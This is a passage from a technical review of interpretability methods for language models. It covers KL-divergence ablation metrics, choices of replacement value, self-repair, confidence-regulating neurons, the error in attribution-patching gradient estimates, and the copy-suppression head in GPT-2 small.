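Each token's term in KL(before ‖ after) is p(t) · ln( p(t) / q(t) ), which is positive if the token lost probability and negative if it gained. The sum of the terms can't be negative, because each term is at least p(t) − q(t) and these differences add to zero over the vocabulary. In this example the total is at least 2.5 nats, whatever happened to the tokens outside the table.

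Nearly all of the divergence comes from "Abuja". The token "Nigeria" became 24 times as likely, but its term is close to zero because its original probability was so small. A list sorted by these terms would therefore show the tokens the model stopped predicting but almost none of the tokens it predicted instead. Reversing the arguments to KL(after ‖ before) gives more weight to tokens that became more likely. For example, "the" rose from at most 0.27 per cent to 12 per cent, which contributes at least 0.45 nats.

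To make both kinds of token visible, we can add q(t) − p(t) to each term of KL(before ‖ after), which leaves the total the same and makes every term zero or positive. "Abuja" then contributes 1.92 nats, "the" at least 0.11, "Nigeria" 0.06 and "Lagos" 0.01. Differences in probability are easier to read, but they don't add up to the divergence used to rank the positions.

Deng and colleagues built their groups from features in adjacent layers that were active on the same words of a prompt, with a correlation above 0.9. They left out features that are active on more than 1 per cent of tokens in a large corpus. They then set each group to zero and measured the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions. For most combinations of a concept and a relation, two or three groups had a much larger effect than the rest.

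The changes in the output tokens were often easy to interpret. Removing the group for China on a prompt about its capital made "Beijing" fall from 97 per cent to below the top five, and other capitals ("Madrid", "Warsaw" and "Rome") took its place. Descriptions drawn from the texts that activate the features would have been a poor guide here, since none of the groups from prompts about Spain had a description that mentioned Spain.

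These lists are clear partly because, for the country prompts, the researchers chose the groups whose removal changed the top tokens in the most sensible way. This approach failed for the translation and verb tasks, so they combined several groups instead. In a stronger test, they used differently worded prompts, removed one concept's group and amplified another's. The model then gave the answer for the amplified concept in 96 per cent of cases for countries, 75 per cent for translation and 48 per cent for verbs.

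To remove a feature, Deng and colleagues replaced the model's activations with the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them, minus the feature. The reconstruction is never exact, so it can change the prediction even when no feature is removed. Comparing the ablated run with a run on the full reconstruction would separate this error from the effect of removing the feature.

### Averages over many positions

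Many studies average the divergence over positions and rank components instead. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) ranked single dimensions of the vectors inside four language models by setting one dimension at a time to zero and averaging the KL divergence over 10,000 predictions. They chose KL over accuracy because they wanted to measure how much the predictions changed, not whether the model got better or worse at a task.

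The study tested cosine similarity, a common measure of how similar two tokens' vectors are. In the final layer of XLNet, a single dimension dominated this measure, yet removing that dimension barely changed the model's predictions. The result was similar for GPT-2 and weaker for BERT. This supports the earlier warning against ranking positions by activation alone.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues averaged the divergence over each answer and removed components cumulatively. They ranked attention heads by *synergy*, a measure of the information that two heads carry together but neither carries alone. The predictions changed more when they removed the most synergistic heads first than when they removed heads in random order. This held for three models, and for a fourth in which they removed *experts*, alternative MLPs that the model switches between, instead of heads. But the synergistic heads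 are concentrated in the middle layers, while a random order draws on every layer, so the difference could partly reflect depth. A better control would be random orders that remove as many heads from each layer as the synergy order does.

The average divergence also doesn't show how the effect is distributed across positions. Suppose removing a head causes a divergence of 1 nat at 2 per cent of positions and 0.001 nats elsewhere. The average is 0.021 nats, and those 2 per cent of positions account for 95 per cent of it. A second head that changes every prediction by 0.021 nats has the same average but a very different role. Reporting the median and the share of the total that comes from the top 1 per cent of positions would distinguish the two heads.

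### What to put in the component's place

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two effects of replacing a component's value. The replacement deletes the information the component carried about the text, and it can also insert false information, which the paper calls *spoofing*. For example, a head's output may normally indicate that a sentence is about Lily. A value taken from another story could indicate that it is about Ben, while the rest of the model still has evidence of Lily. The output may then change because of this contradiction rather than because the original information is missing.

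| Replacement | Value used | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | The component may never take this value on real text |
| Mean | The component's average over many texts | Little changes where the component is already near its average |
| Resampled | Its value on a randomly chosen text | It inserts information about that text, and results vary between samples |
| Counterfactual | Its value on a matched text with the relevant detail changed | Someone has to construct suitable pairs |
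| Optimal | The constant that changes the predictions least on average | It takes a separate optimisation for each component |

Li and Janson proposed replacing a component's output with the optimal constant, which has the smallest average effect of any replacement that carries no information about the current text. This constant deletes as much information as a zero, mean or resampled value does, so they attribute any additional effect of those values to spoofing.

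The comparison used GPT-2 small and the MIB task in which the model must pick the right one of two names. For the median head or MLP, replacing the output with the optimal constant changed the predictions only 11 per cent as much as replacing it with zero, 18 per cent as much as using a resampled value and 33 per cent as much as using the mean. On this account, most of the effect measured with the usual replacements is spoofing. The choice of replacement also affects how components rank. The ranking under counterfactual replacement had a correlation of 0.91 with the ranking under optimal constants, 0.83 with the rankings under resampled values and under means, and 0.59 with the ranking under zeros.

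The optimal constant is guaranteed to have the smallest effect only on average over a collection of texts. At a single position, it may disturb the prediction more than the mean does, so the guarantee doesn't determine how to rank positions. Both replacements also miss a component's constant contribution. If a neuron adds the same vector at every position, both replacements equal its actual value, and its score is zero. Setting the neuron to zero would show whether the model relies on that vector.

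The difference between mean and resampled values matters most for ranking positions. In the earlier four-token example, if a component's activation is 1 at the current position and is 0 or 2 equally often on other texts, its mean is 1, so mean ablation changes nothing and the divergence is zero. Resampling changes the activation by one unit in either direction, and the divergence averages 0.058 nats. Mean ablation thus ranks positions by how far the component's activation is from its mean, and zero ablation by how large the activation is, both weighted by how much the output depends on that activation.

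When the logits depend linearly on the component, the average divergence over resampled values is at least as high as the divergence for their mean, because KL(p ‖ q) is convex in the logits. The percentages for GPT-2 small fit this pattern, although most of its components also act through nonlinear layers.

### Divergence and loss

A KL divergence is never negative, so it can't show whether the component was helping, but the change in training loss can. If the next token of the text is t, ablation changes the loss at that position by ln( p(t) / q(t) ). In the example about Nigeria, the loss rises by 3.2 nats if the text continues with "Abuja" but falls by 0.44 if it continues with "Lagos". The divergence is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on the actual next token.

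If the next token were drawn from the model's original prediction p, the average change in loss would be Σ p(t) · ln( p(t) / q(t) ), which is KL(p ‖ q). So if the model's probabilities matched the true frequencies in every context, the average rise in loss over many texts would equal the average divergence, and no ablation could improve the model on average. Apart from chance variation in the texts, a component whose removal causes a large average divergence but barely changes the average loss must act where the model's probabilities are wrong.

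The change in loss at a single position is a noisy measure because it depends on which of several reasonable words the writer happened to choose. Divergence is better for finding the positions where a component matters, while the change in loss over many of those positions is better for judging whether the component helps. The same two runs provide both measures, so printing the change in loss beside each divergence would require no extra runs.

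### Self-repair

Ablation measures a component's total effect, which includes every later layer's response to the removal. The total effect may exceed the direct effect, because removing a component takes away its own contribution to the logits and may also break later computations that depend on it.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the opposite in most layers of a language model with 7 billion parameters. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one layer at a time with its value on other prompts. They measured the logit of the token that the intact model ranked first. After they removed an attention layer, a later one often contributed more to that token's logit. Some later MLPs, which normally lower that logit, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses together restored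 about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

Whether a low score is accurate depends on which of the two responses produced it. Suppose a head raises a logit by 1.0 and an MLP, reacting to the head, lowers it by 0.7. Removing the head removes both effects, so the logit falls by 0.3. This matches the head's net contribution in the intact model, so the ablation measures it fairly. Suppose instead that a backup head adds nothing until the first head is removed, and then adds 0.7. The logit again falls by 0.3, but the first head was contributing 1.0, so the ablation understates its contribution.

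Cancellation of the first kind is common even without ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. In five of seven model families, each layer partly reversed the contribution of the one before it, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When they changed the strength of a layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) goes further and argues that compensation is a fixed property of the intact model that ablation only reveals. It describes zero, mean and resampled values as different doses of the same intervention, and says the data determine the size of each dose.

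In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads, which are smaller than whole layers, and measured the effect on a broad sample of training text, with a million tokens for the smaller models. They defined self-repair as the actual change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

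They found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of several model families, but it was incomplete and very uneven. For the same head, the layers after it could restore nearly all of the lost effect at one token and none at the next. At some tokens these layers overcompensated, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. Some heads had large direct effects that had no clear relation to the change in the logit when the head was removed.

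Rushing and Nanda argue that incomplete self-repair does limited damage to searches for important components, because a few components matter far more than the rest and will usually stay at the top. The argument is weaker for a ranking of positions, because that ranking compares the same head at different tokens, and self-repair varies most across tokens. The top positions may be those where the head contributes most, or those where the rest of the model fails to compensate for its removal. Listing the head's direct effect beside the divergence would help distinguish the two cases.

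Part of the repair requires no backup at all. Before the unembedding, a step called *LayerNorm* divides the residual stream by a scale S that is proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, so the new scale S′ is smaller and the remaining logits grow. Rushing and Nanda derive the resulting change for a head in the last layer:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · (change in direct effect)

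If the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S is 2 per cent larger than S′, the change is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2 per cent change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution. They estimate that LayerNorm offsets around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, but treat the figure as a rough indication.

The choice of replacement also affects how often the scale shrinks. For one head in Pythia-160M, at the 2 per cent of tokens where its direct effect was highest, the scale shrank in 91 per cent of cases with resampled values, 99 per cent with the mean and 100 per cent with zero. Rushing and Nanda suggest either holding the scale fixed or avoiding zero ablation.

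These experiments measured the logit of one token, so their percentages don't apply to KL divergence. A smaller scale increases the differences between all logits, which can restore the correct token's logit while making the distribution sharper. How much self-repair reduces per-position KL is an open question.

To find dormant backups, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measures each candidate's ablation effect twice, once with the main component in place and once with it removed. Ablating a backup has little effect in the first case and a large effect in the second. Ranking candidates by this increase agreed with direct measurements of repair in 11 of 12 test cases outside the names task. The method needs a main component to start from, so it can supplement a ranking of single ablations but can't replace it.

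Removing several components in sequence shows how the responses build up. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) did this for ten heads in Pythia-410M that retrieve information from earlier in the text. As more of these heads were removed, backup heads contributed more, and the heads that normally suppress copied tokens did so less, until almost no suppression was left by the tenth removal. Deleting only the retrieval heads' direct input to the backup heads did not trigger the backup, so the signal must reach them indirectly.

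### Neurons that regulate confidence

Some neurons act mainly through the scale S, and for them a ranking of output tokens is misleading even when the divergence is accurate. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) studies these *entropy neurons* in the last layer of several models. Each neuron writes a long vector into the residual stream, but in directions that the unembedding maps to almost zero. GPT-2 small has about a dozen such directions out of 768. The vector adds almost nothing to any logit directly, but it makes the residual stream longer, so LayerNorm divides everything by a larger number and the logits move closer together.

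To test this, Stolfo and colleagues fixed neurons at their mean values and measured the absolute change in loss, first with S free to change and then with S held at its original value. Holding S fixed made no significant difference for 100 random neurons but a large difference for six entropy neurons, leaving only a small fraction of the change in loss for some of them.

In the four-token example, the logits are 2 for "Ben", 1 for "Tom", 0 for "she" and −8 for "izing". If removing an entropy neuron halves S and so doubles every logit, the probability of "Ben" rises from 0.67 to 0.87, and "Tom" and "she" fall to 0.12 and 0.02. The order of the tokens stays the same, and the divergence is 0.16 nats. The loss falls by 0.26 nats if "Ben" comes next, but rises by 1.74 if "she" does. With the neuron in place, the loss is therefore slightly higher when the model's top prediction is right and much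 lower when it is wrong.

Stolfo and colleagues found this pattern in a real neuron, neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 small. It slightly raised the loss on correct predictions but prevented large losses on confident errors. In one text, the model wrongly predicted that "otherapy" would follow "Mes", and the neuron reduced the resulting loss. The neuron had an especially large effect on repeated text, where models become very confident. When the researchers capped its activation during the repetition at its earlier average, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70 per cent.

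The usual lists of output tokens would not reveal this role. Multiplying the neuron's output weights by the unembedding gives small values that are nearly the same for every token. After ablation, the token that gains most is whichever one the model already favoured, so "Ben" would top the list in one story and "dog" in another. A logit gradient that includes LayerNorm would not reveal the role either, because a change in scale moves each logit in proportion to its size. In the example, "izing" would come first and "Ben" second. A reader could easily conclude that the component has no consistent function, or that it suppresses names.

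Two more measurements would prevent this. The change in entropy at each position shows whether the component makes predictions more or less certain, and repeating the ablation with S fixed shows how much of the effect passes through the final LayerNorm's scale. The second measurement also matters for older results. Timkey and van Schijndel removed dimensions by setting LayerNorm's output weights to zero, which leaves S unchanged, so their final-layer scores omit any influence a dimension has through the scale.

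Stolfo and colleagues also describe *token frequency neurons*, which change confidence without relying on the scale. They raise or lower every logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. One such neuron in Pythia-410M promotes rare tokens and suppresses common ones. Although it suppresses common tokens, it moves predictions closer to the overall token frequencies, apparently because the model otherwise predicts common tokens even more often than they occur. A list of five promoted tokens could show that the neuron favours rare tokens, but not that it makes the model less confident. To detect the change in confidence, Stolfo and colleagues measured how far the whole prediction was from the overall token frequencies before and after ablation.

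## How well gradients predict the effect of an intervention

Both of L3D's lists consist of gradients rather than ablation effects, but readers will use them to guess what would happen if the component changed noticeably. Several studies have tested such guesses, mostly for heads and neurons.

### A straight-line estimate

Attribution patching, as noted earlier, estimates the result of activation patching from a gradient. Suppose a component's activation is a on one text and a + δ on another, and M is a number computed from the output, such as the difference between two answers' logits. Then:

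measured effect = M(a + δ) − M(a)

gradient estimate = M′(a) · δ

If the component has several activations, the product is a dot product. The estimate uses the tangent at a, so it is exact only if M is linear between the two activations.

Suppose a head gives the decisive word in a sentence an attention weight of σ(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a)), which is softmax with two options. The right answer's logit exceeds the wrong one's by M = 4 · σ(a). M is 2.92 on a text where a is 1 and 3.99 on a text where a is 6, so patching from either text to the other changes M by 1.07.

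Starting from 6, the slope is only 0.0099, so the estimate for a change of −5 is −0.05, about a twentieth of the true effect. This error is due to *saturation*, where the curve is flat at the starting point but steep farther away. Starting from 1, the slope is 0.79, so the estimate for a change of +5 is 3.93, nearly four times the true effect. This is more than M could possibly rise, since M can never exceed 4. The estimate is too large because it assumes a constant slope and ignores the *curvature*: the slope is steep at first and then falls. A head can therefore look negligible or dominant depending on which of the two texts is used to compute the gradient.

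### Wrong sizes and wrong order

Syed and colleagues compared gradient estimates for the connections between components with the measured effects. The R² was 0.27, and the estimates were about twice as large as the true effects. Doubling every score leaves a ranking unchanged, so the scatter is the more serious problem. If the R² comes from a straight-line fit, it corresponds to a correlation of about 0.52.

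Their method nevertheless recovered known circuits better than ACDC, which tests connections one at a time. Recovering a circuit only requires ranking its connections above the others, so inaccurate estimates can still be useful.

In their 2024 paper on AtP\*, a modified form of attribution patching, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues tested how well fast methods rank components by their true effects in Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters. They patched components in the order of each method's estimates and counted the runs needed to find those with the largest true effects. Plain attribution patching did better than the other fast methods they tried, but it missed important components for two reasons.

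One was saturated attention, as in the example above. AtP\* recomputes the attention weights exactly from the replaced query or key and uses the gradient only for the computation after them. In the example, the attention weight falls from 0.998 to 0.731 and the slope of M with respect to it is 4, so the estimated effect is 4 × (0.731 − 0.998) = −1.07, which is correct.

Gradient estimates can also fail when effects along different paths cancel. Suppose a head raises M by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.80 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.20. If the gradient estimates the second effect as −0.98 instead of −0.80, the estimated total is 0.02 and the head drops far down the ranking. AtP\* repeats the backward pass with the gradient blocked at a different layer each time, then averages the absolute results, so that opposing paths can't cancel in every pass. Self-repair can also produce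 opposing paths, but it changes the measured effect itself, whereas this error affects only the estimate.

### Where the error arises

*When Attribution Patching Lies* separates the error of a gradient estimate into two parts:

measured effect − gradient estimate = ½ · δᵀHδ + remainder

H is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of M with respect to the component's activations. The first part grows with the square of the change and the remainder grows with the cube, so the first part dominates for small changes.

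The paper attributes most of the error to the network downstream of the component. For a neuron with input z and activation function f, the chain rule gives two sources of curvature. If G is the output measure as a function of the neuron's output, then

M″(z) = G′ · f″(z) + G″ · f′(z)²

The first term is the curvature of the neuron's activation function, scaled by the downstream slope G′. The second is the curvature of the rest of the network. Across three models, the paper finds that M″ is larger than f″ by a factor of 2 to 66 and that the two have a correlation of 0.04. A correction based on f″ alone left an error of more than 750 per cent.

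This comparison is weaker than it looks, because it uses f″ alone, while the first term also includes the factor G′. G′ varies between neurons, so the correlation could be near zero whichever term dominates. Other results in the same paper suggest that the activation function matters a great deal. Only that function lies between a neuron's input and its output, yet in Pythia-410M the median error was 35 per cent for patches to the input and 4 per cent for patches to the output. In Pythia-2.8B the figures were 35 and 6 per cent.

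The paper patches each attention head's output, after the head's own softmax, so any error must arise later in the model. The median error for heads was 4 to 7 per cent in four models. Researchers can therefore avoid much of the error when ranking neurons by taking gradients at the neurons' outputs, but they still have to deal with error from later layers when ranking heads.

### The reliability score and the correction

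The Hessian of a large component has too many entries to compute, but the correction needs only its product with δ. For one component, the procedure is:

1. Run the model and compute the gradient of M with respect to the component's activation. Keep the record of the calculation so that the gradient can itself be differentiated.
2. Multiply the gradient by δ. This is the ordinary attribution patching estimate.
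3. Differentiate that product with respect to the activation. The result is Hδ, the *Hessian-vector product*.
4. Multiply Hδ by δ and halve it. This gives the quadratic term, ½ · δᵀHδ.
5. Divide the absolute value of the quadratic term by the absolute value of the estimate. This is the *reliability score*.
6. If the score is above a chosen threshold, add the quadratic term to the estimate.

A score near 0 means the curvature hardly matters for this change, and a score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. For a large change, the quadratic term can overshoot. The paper's multi-step version divides the change into equal parts and repeats the calculation at the start of each. With K steps, the bound on the remaining error shrinks by a factor of K².

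The table applies the procedure to the attention example.

| Change in a | Measured effect | Gradient estimate | Reliability score | Corrected, one step | Corrected, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 to 6 | 1.07 | 3.93 | 1.16 | −0.61 | 1.01 |
| 6 to 1 | −1.07 | −0.05 | 2.49 | −0.17 | −1.00 |

One step of the correction is enough for the small change, but it gives the wrong sign for the change from 1 to 6 and recovers only a sixth of the effect for the saturated head. The score indicates a problem in both of those cases. It doesn't indicate one when a unit is completely switched off, because the unit's slope and curvature are then both exactly zero.

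The paper tested the score on 3,600 measurements of heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. A threshold of 0.3 caught 89 per cent of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but it flagged 40 per cent of all components, and only 36 per cent of the flags were correct. The score is therefore better for choosing which components to check than for identifying which estimates are wrong.

The correction takes less compute than activation patching only if one Hessian-vector product serves many components. Patching one component takes one forward run and gives the exact effect. A Hessian-vector product for the same component takes more compute than that, and the five-step version needs several runs with the activation partly replaced.

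The paper obtains this saving by putting the changes to all components into a single product. The result for component i then includes terms of the form δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ, which describe how its effect depends on changes to the other components. Activation patching of component i alone does not include these terms, so the shared product is a good correction only where the interactions are small or cancel.

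### Errors at the top of the ranking

The error can be much larger for the most important components than for a typical one. For heads in Pythia-410M on factual prompts, the median error was 4 per cent, but the average error for the five heads with the largest measured effects was 69 per cent of the range of measured effects.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* reports this top-five error and a rank correlation for several models. In the names task, the model must choose the correct one of two people. In the years task, it continues a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1742 to the year 17", where any correct continuation is a number above 42. In both tasks, M is the log-probability of the correct token. Kendall's τ compares the gradient's ranking of all the heads with the measured ranking, and is 1 if they agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated.

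| Model and task | Top-five error, gradient | Corrected, one step | Corrected, five steps | Kendall's τ, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 18% | 12% | 3% | 0.57 |
| GPT-2 small, years | 44% | 34% | 23% | 0.69 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22% | 47% | 18% | 0.35 |
| Gemma-2-2B, names | 17% | 9% | 7% | 0.65 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 52% | 43% | 41% | 0.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 20% | 8% | 4% | 0.41 |

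Smaller errors in the predicted effect sizes did not always come with a more accurate ranking. Gemma-2-2B on facts has the largest top-five error but the highest rank correlation (τ), while Llama-3.1-8B has a small error and a low correlation. The one-step correction barely affected the overall order. The largest improvement in τ among these tasks was 0.015, and for GPT-2 on names τ fell by 0.001.

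The correction mattered more near the top of the list. On the names task in GPT-2, the ten heads with the largest estimates included eight of the measured top ten before the correction and nine after it. One head in layer 4 ranked seventh, with a measured effect of 0.77, but its gradient estimate of 0.17 ranked twenty-seventh. Its reliability score was 1.32. The correction raised its estimate to 0.40 and its rank to twelfth. On the years task, the average overlap between the five heads with the largest estimates and the measured top five rose from 70 per cent to 73 per cent with one step and 83 per cent with five.

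Integrated gradients along a component's own path should approach the measured effect as the number of steps increases, as they did in the small specified transformer. On the names task in Pythia-410M, however, the error was 17 per cent with 10 steps and 18 per cent with 35. For Gemma-2-2B on facts, it was still 41 per cent with 10 steps. Either these paths contain very sharp bends, or the gradient calculation and the patching experiment differ for some reason other than curvature. If they differ, the table overstates the error that comes from using gradients.

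The paper also compared its correction with AtP\* on 20 prompts in Pythia-410M. For heads, the error was 4.4 per cent with plain gradients, 2.9 with AtP\* and 1.0 with the one-step correction. For neurons patched at their inputs, the error was 35.2 per cent with plain gradients, 33.8 with AtP\* and 11.7 with the correction. The AtP\* figures come from a reimplementation based on its published description. The paper lists AtP\* as needing one backward pass, but the method's remedy for cancellation needs one for each layer, so the version tested may have been incomplete. The comparison also measured the size of the errors, whereas AtP\* was designed to find components that the ranking misses.

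### Correcting estimates with a few exact measurements

Another approach is to measure the exact effects of a few components, which takes one forward run each, and use them to correct the gradient estimates for the rest. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) call their version Guided-AP in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*. Two of the three also wrote *When Attribution Patching Lies*, so the two papers aren't independent evidence of how large attribution patching's errors are.

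An illustrative example on GPT-2 shows why a few measurements can help. Four components accounted for 80 per cent of the total error on the test prompts. A component's error on one set of prompts also predicted its error on another, and the errors tended to have the same sign.

For a single prompt, Guided-AP computes gradient estimates for all the neurons in a layer and sorts the neurons by estimate size into eight equal groups. It draws a small sample evenly from the groups, patches those neurons and records the errors of their estimates. It then adds the median error to every estimate it hasn't checked. It uses the rest of its patching budget on the neurons with the largest estimates.

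Zhang and colleagues tested Guided-AP on three layers of Gemma-2-9B, each with 14,336 neurons. They made 256 exact measurements per layer and used the difference between two answers' logits as M. Compared with spending the same running time patching only the neurons with the largest estimates, Guided-AP lowered the mean absolute error by 17 per cent on the names task, 26 per cent on factual completion and 20 per cent on subject–verb agreement. The shift made the result worse in eight of nine combinations of model and task when it came from the errors of the largest estimates instead of the even sample.

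The estimates of effect size improved, but the ranking did not. Both methods found nearly all of the ten neurons with the largest effects. The shift adds the same amount to every unchecked estimate, so it can change their order by absolute value but not by signed value.

Guided-AP can also learn a separate correction for each component from earlier prompts. For attention heads in two Qwen models, this reduced the error of average effects on factual completion by 75 to 79 per cent, but on the names task in one of the models it raised the error by 52 per cent. Zhang and colleagues link the failure to the choice of calibration measurements, which came disproportionately from prompts where a head's estimate was large. The errors on those prompts didn't represent the errors on the rest. A researcher who checks only the top positions on an L3D list and applies their average error to all the others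 could run into the same problem.

### Gradients halfway between two texts

The error also depends on where the gradient is taken. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compares gradients at the original activation with gradients halfway between the original and the replacement. It studies the last layer's output at the final position, where replacing the whole vector changes the prediction exactly as replacing the whole text does.

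Most of the test sets are mirrored, meaning they contain every pair of texts in both directions. On these sets, averaging a pair's two starting-point estimates averages the slopes at both ends of the path, which is the trapezoid rule for the area under the slope. The halfway gradient gives the midpoint rule. If the third derivative of M along the path is c, the leading errors are c/12 for the trapezoid rule and −c/24 for the midpoint rule, so the halfway estimate should have half the error, with the opposite sign.

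The attention example follows this pattern closely, even though its curve bends sharply. Between a = 1 and a = 6, the starting-point estimates in the two directions are 3.93 and 0.05 after matching their signs, and their average is 1.99. The slope at the midpoint, a = 3.5, gives an estimate of 0.57. The true effect is 1.07, so the average has an error of 0.92 and the midpoint estimate has an error of −0.50, which is −0.54 times the first error.

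On the mirrored sets, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median ratio of −0.52 over 13 models. The two errors had opposite signs in 880 of the 882 combinations of model and task where neither error was zero. Tanyel and Ayvaz left Gemma-2-9B out of this count after seeing its results, because that model compresses its final logits and the approximation describes it less well. In the other models, the halfway estimate was close to the true average effect, with a median distance of at most 3.8 per cent in each.

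The errors have opposite signs, so averaging the two estimates can cancel some of the error. Simpson's rule is a weighted average that gives the halfway estimate twice the weight of the other, and in the example it gives 1.04. In the experiments, this average was closer to the true effect than either estimate in all but three of the mirrored tasks.

These results concern the average effects of a whole vector just before the final normalisation and unembedding, and they do not test a ranking of components. The −½ ratio also doesn't generally hold earlier in the network, where the remaining computation differs between the two directions of a pair. For an isolated head, computing the halfway gradient would require a run with that head's activation half replaced, but a run with it fully replaced would already give the exact effect.

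### What carries over to L3D's lists

The algebra of the error applies to both weights and activations, but the experiments above all concern activations. Activation patching ends at a definite point, the activation on the other text, so an estimate of the patch's effect can be checked against the actual effect. L3D's impact score is a slope with no end point, so it can be exactly right and still mislead someone who uses it to predict the effect of a large change.

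The accuracy of gradient estimates depends on the size of the move, so that size should be settled first. In Gemma-2-2B, the median error of the estimates for attention heads was 7 per cent when the replacement came from a text with one changed token, 16 per cent when it came from an unrelated prompt, and 18 per cent when it was zero. Learned features usually make smaller contributions than whole heads. For about 2,500 features in each of two layers of GPT-2, the correlation between gradient estimates and measured effects was at least 0.9996. Gradients may predict the effects of small moves along a subnetwork equally well, but it is unknown how small those moves must be.

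The reliability score offers a way to find out. For a move of length δ along a subnetwork's output vector v, it becomes

R(δ) = δ · |vᵀHv| / (2 · |s|)

where s is the slope of the divergence from one reference along v, and H now contains second derivatives with respect to the weights. The score grows in proportion to δ, so it reaches 0.3 at δ = 0.6 · |s| / |vᵀHv|. Printing this length beside each impact score would show roughly how far the slope can be trusted. With 100 subnetworks, five positions and ten references, the published table would need 5,000 Hessian-vector products, which is feasible for a model of this size.

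There are two reasons to expect more curvature in weights than in activations. An attention score is the product of a query and a key, so if a subnetwork changes the weights behind both, the score contains a term in δ² even before the softmax. A weight change also acts at every position.

Gradients may predict the list of output tokens slightly better than the list of positions. *When Attribution Patching Lies* compared output measures for 128 neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M. The error was 33 per cent for a raw logit, 39 per cent for a difference between two logits and 41 per cent for a log-probability. The paper attributes the difference in error to the final softmax, which adds curvature. But the uncertainty ranges overlap, and the experiment measured chosen answers rather than the whole vocabulary. No one has tested whether the five tokens with the largest logit gradients are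 also the five whose logits change most after a finite move.

These studies also don't test L3D's ranking of positions. They compare many components on the same prompt, while L3D compares many positions for the same component. The GPT-2 example from Zhang and colleagues is mildly encouraging, because an error that recurs from text to text has little effect on a ranking of texts. But their prompts all came from one task, while L3D's positions come from unrelated sentences. A subnetwork may act on saturated attention in one sentence and unsaturated attention in another, so the error may not recur.

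Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, come closest to L3D because they rank heads and MLP matrices by gradients with respect to the weights. They average the gradients over paraphrases of each prompt, find the main directions that the averaged gradients share within each layer's heads or MLP, and score each head or matrix by its share in those directions. On the names task in GPT-2 small, they report that the top-ranked heads all belonged to the known circuit. Weight gradients can therefore put the right heads first, but they checked the ranking by replacing activations and didn't change any weights.

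To test this directly on the story model, a researcher could move the weights a fixed distance in both directions along each subnetwork and record how the divergence from the same references changes at every position. They could then count how many of the five published positions remain in the top five, and do the same for the output tokens. Repeating the test at several distances would show how far the weights can move before the predicted effect sizes become unreliable, and how far before the predicted order does.

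## Case studies that went from a ranking to a mechanism

A ranking can correctly predict what happens when a component changes without explaining how the component works. A mechanism has to specify what the component responds to, what it computes and how the result reaches the output. One study started from a ranking of positions and worked out most of the mechanism of a single attention head. A newer method searches for mechanisms in all the attention and MLP weights of a small language model at once.

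### From ranked completions to a hypothesis

Earlier studies had found that head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small (L10H7) lowers the logit of the correct name in the names task. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) investigated what the head does on ordinary web text.

The study replaced the head's effect on the output with its average and ranked completions (a position together with the token that actually comes next) by how much the loss rose. The top 5 per cent accounted for half of the head's total reduction in loss.

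These completions suggested a pattern that McDougall and colleagues call *copy suppression*. In "All's fair in love and", the layers before L10H7 predict "love" because the word has just occurred. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for other words, including the correct one, "war". To count how often this happens, they turned the pattern into three conditions:

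1. Just before the head acts, the model's ten most likely predictions include a token that has already occurred in the text.
2. That token is one of the two to which the head attends most.
3. It is also one of the ten output tokens whose logits the head lowers most.

Of the completions sampled from the top 5 per cent, 80 per cent met all three conditions. Checking the conditions required the prediction at the head's input, the head's attention and the sign of its effect on each logit, none of which the ranking contains.

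The 80 per cent also describes only the top of the ranking. If the sampled completions all count equally, copy suppression in this group accounts for about 40 per cent of the head's reduction in loss. The ranking leaves out the completions where the head does harm, which were almost as common as those where it helps. Repeating the count on randomly chosen completions would show how much of the 80 per cent comes from selecting the top.

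### Checking the hypothesis against the weights

The next step used the head's weights instead of its top-ranked texts. One set of weights determines where the head attends by comparing a *query* vector from the current position with a *key* vector from each earlier position. The other set turns what the head reads at those positions into a vector that the head adds to the residual stream. Both operations are matrix multiplications, so a researcher can calculate the result for every entry in the vocabulary.

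To study the head's output, McDougall and colleagues calculated a matrix in which each column shows how attending to one token changes the logits of all tokens, including that one. If the head suppresses what it attends to, a token's effect on its own logit should be among the most negative numbers in its column. It was among the ten most negative for 84.7 per cent of the vocabulary, whereas a randomly chosen entry would be among them about 0.02 per cent of the time. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the". On real text, when the head gave a token more than 10 per cent of its attention, that token was among the ten most suppressed in 78 per cent of cases.

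To test attention, they used the prediction of a single token as the query and compared it with every token that could have occurred earlier. The best match was the predicted token itself for 95.7% of the vocabulary.

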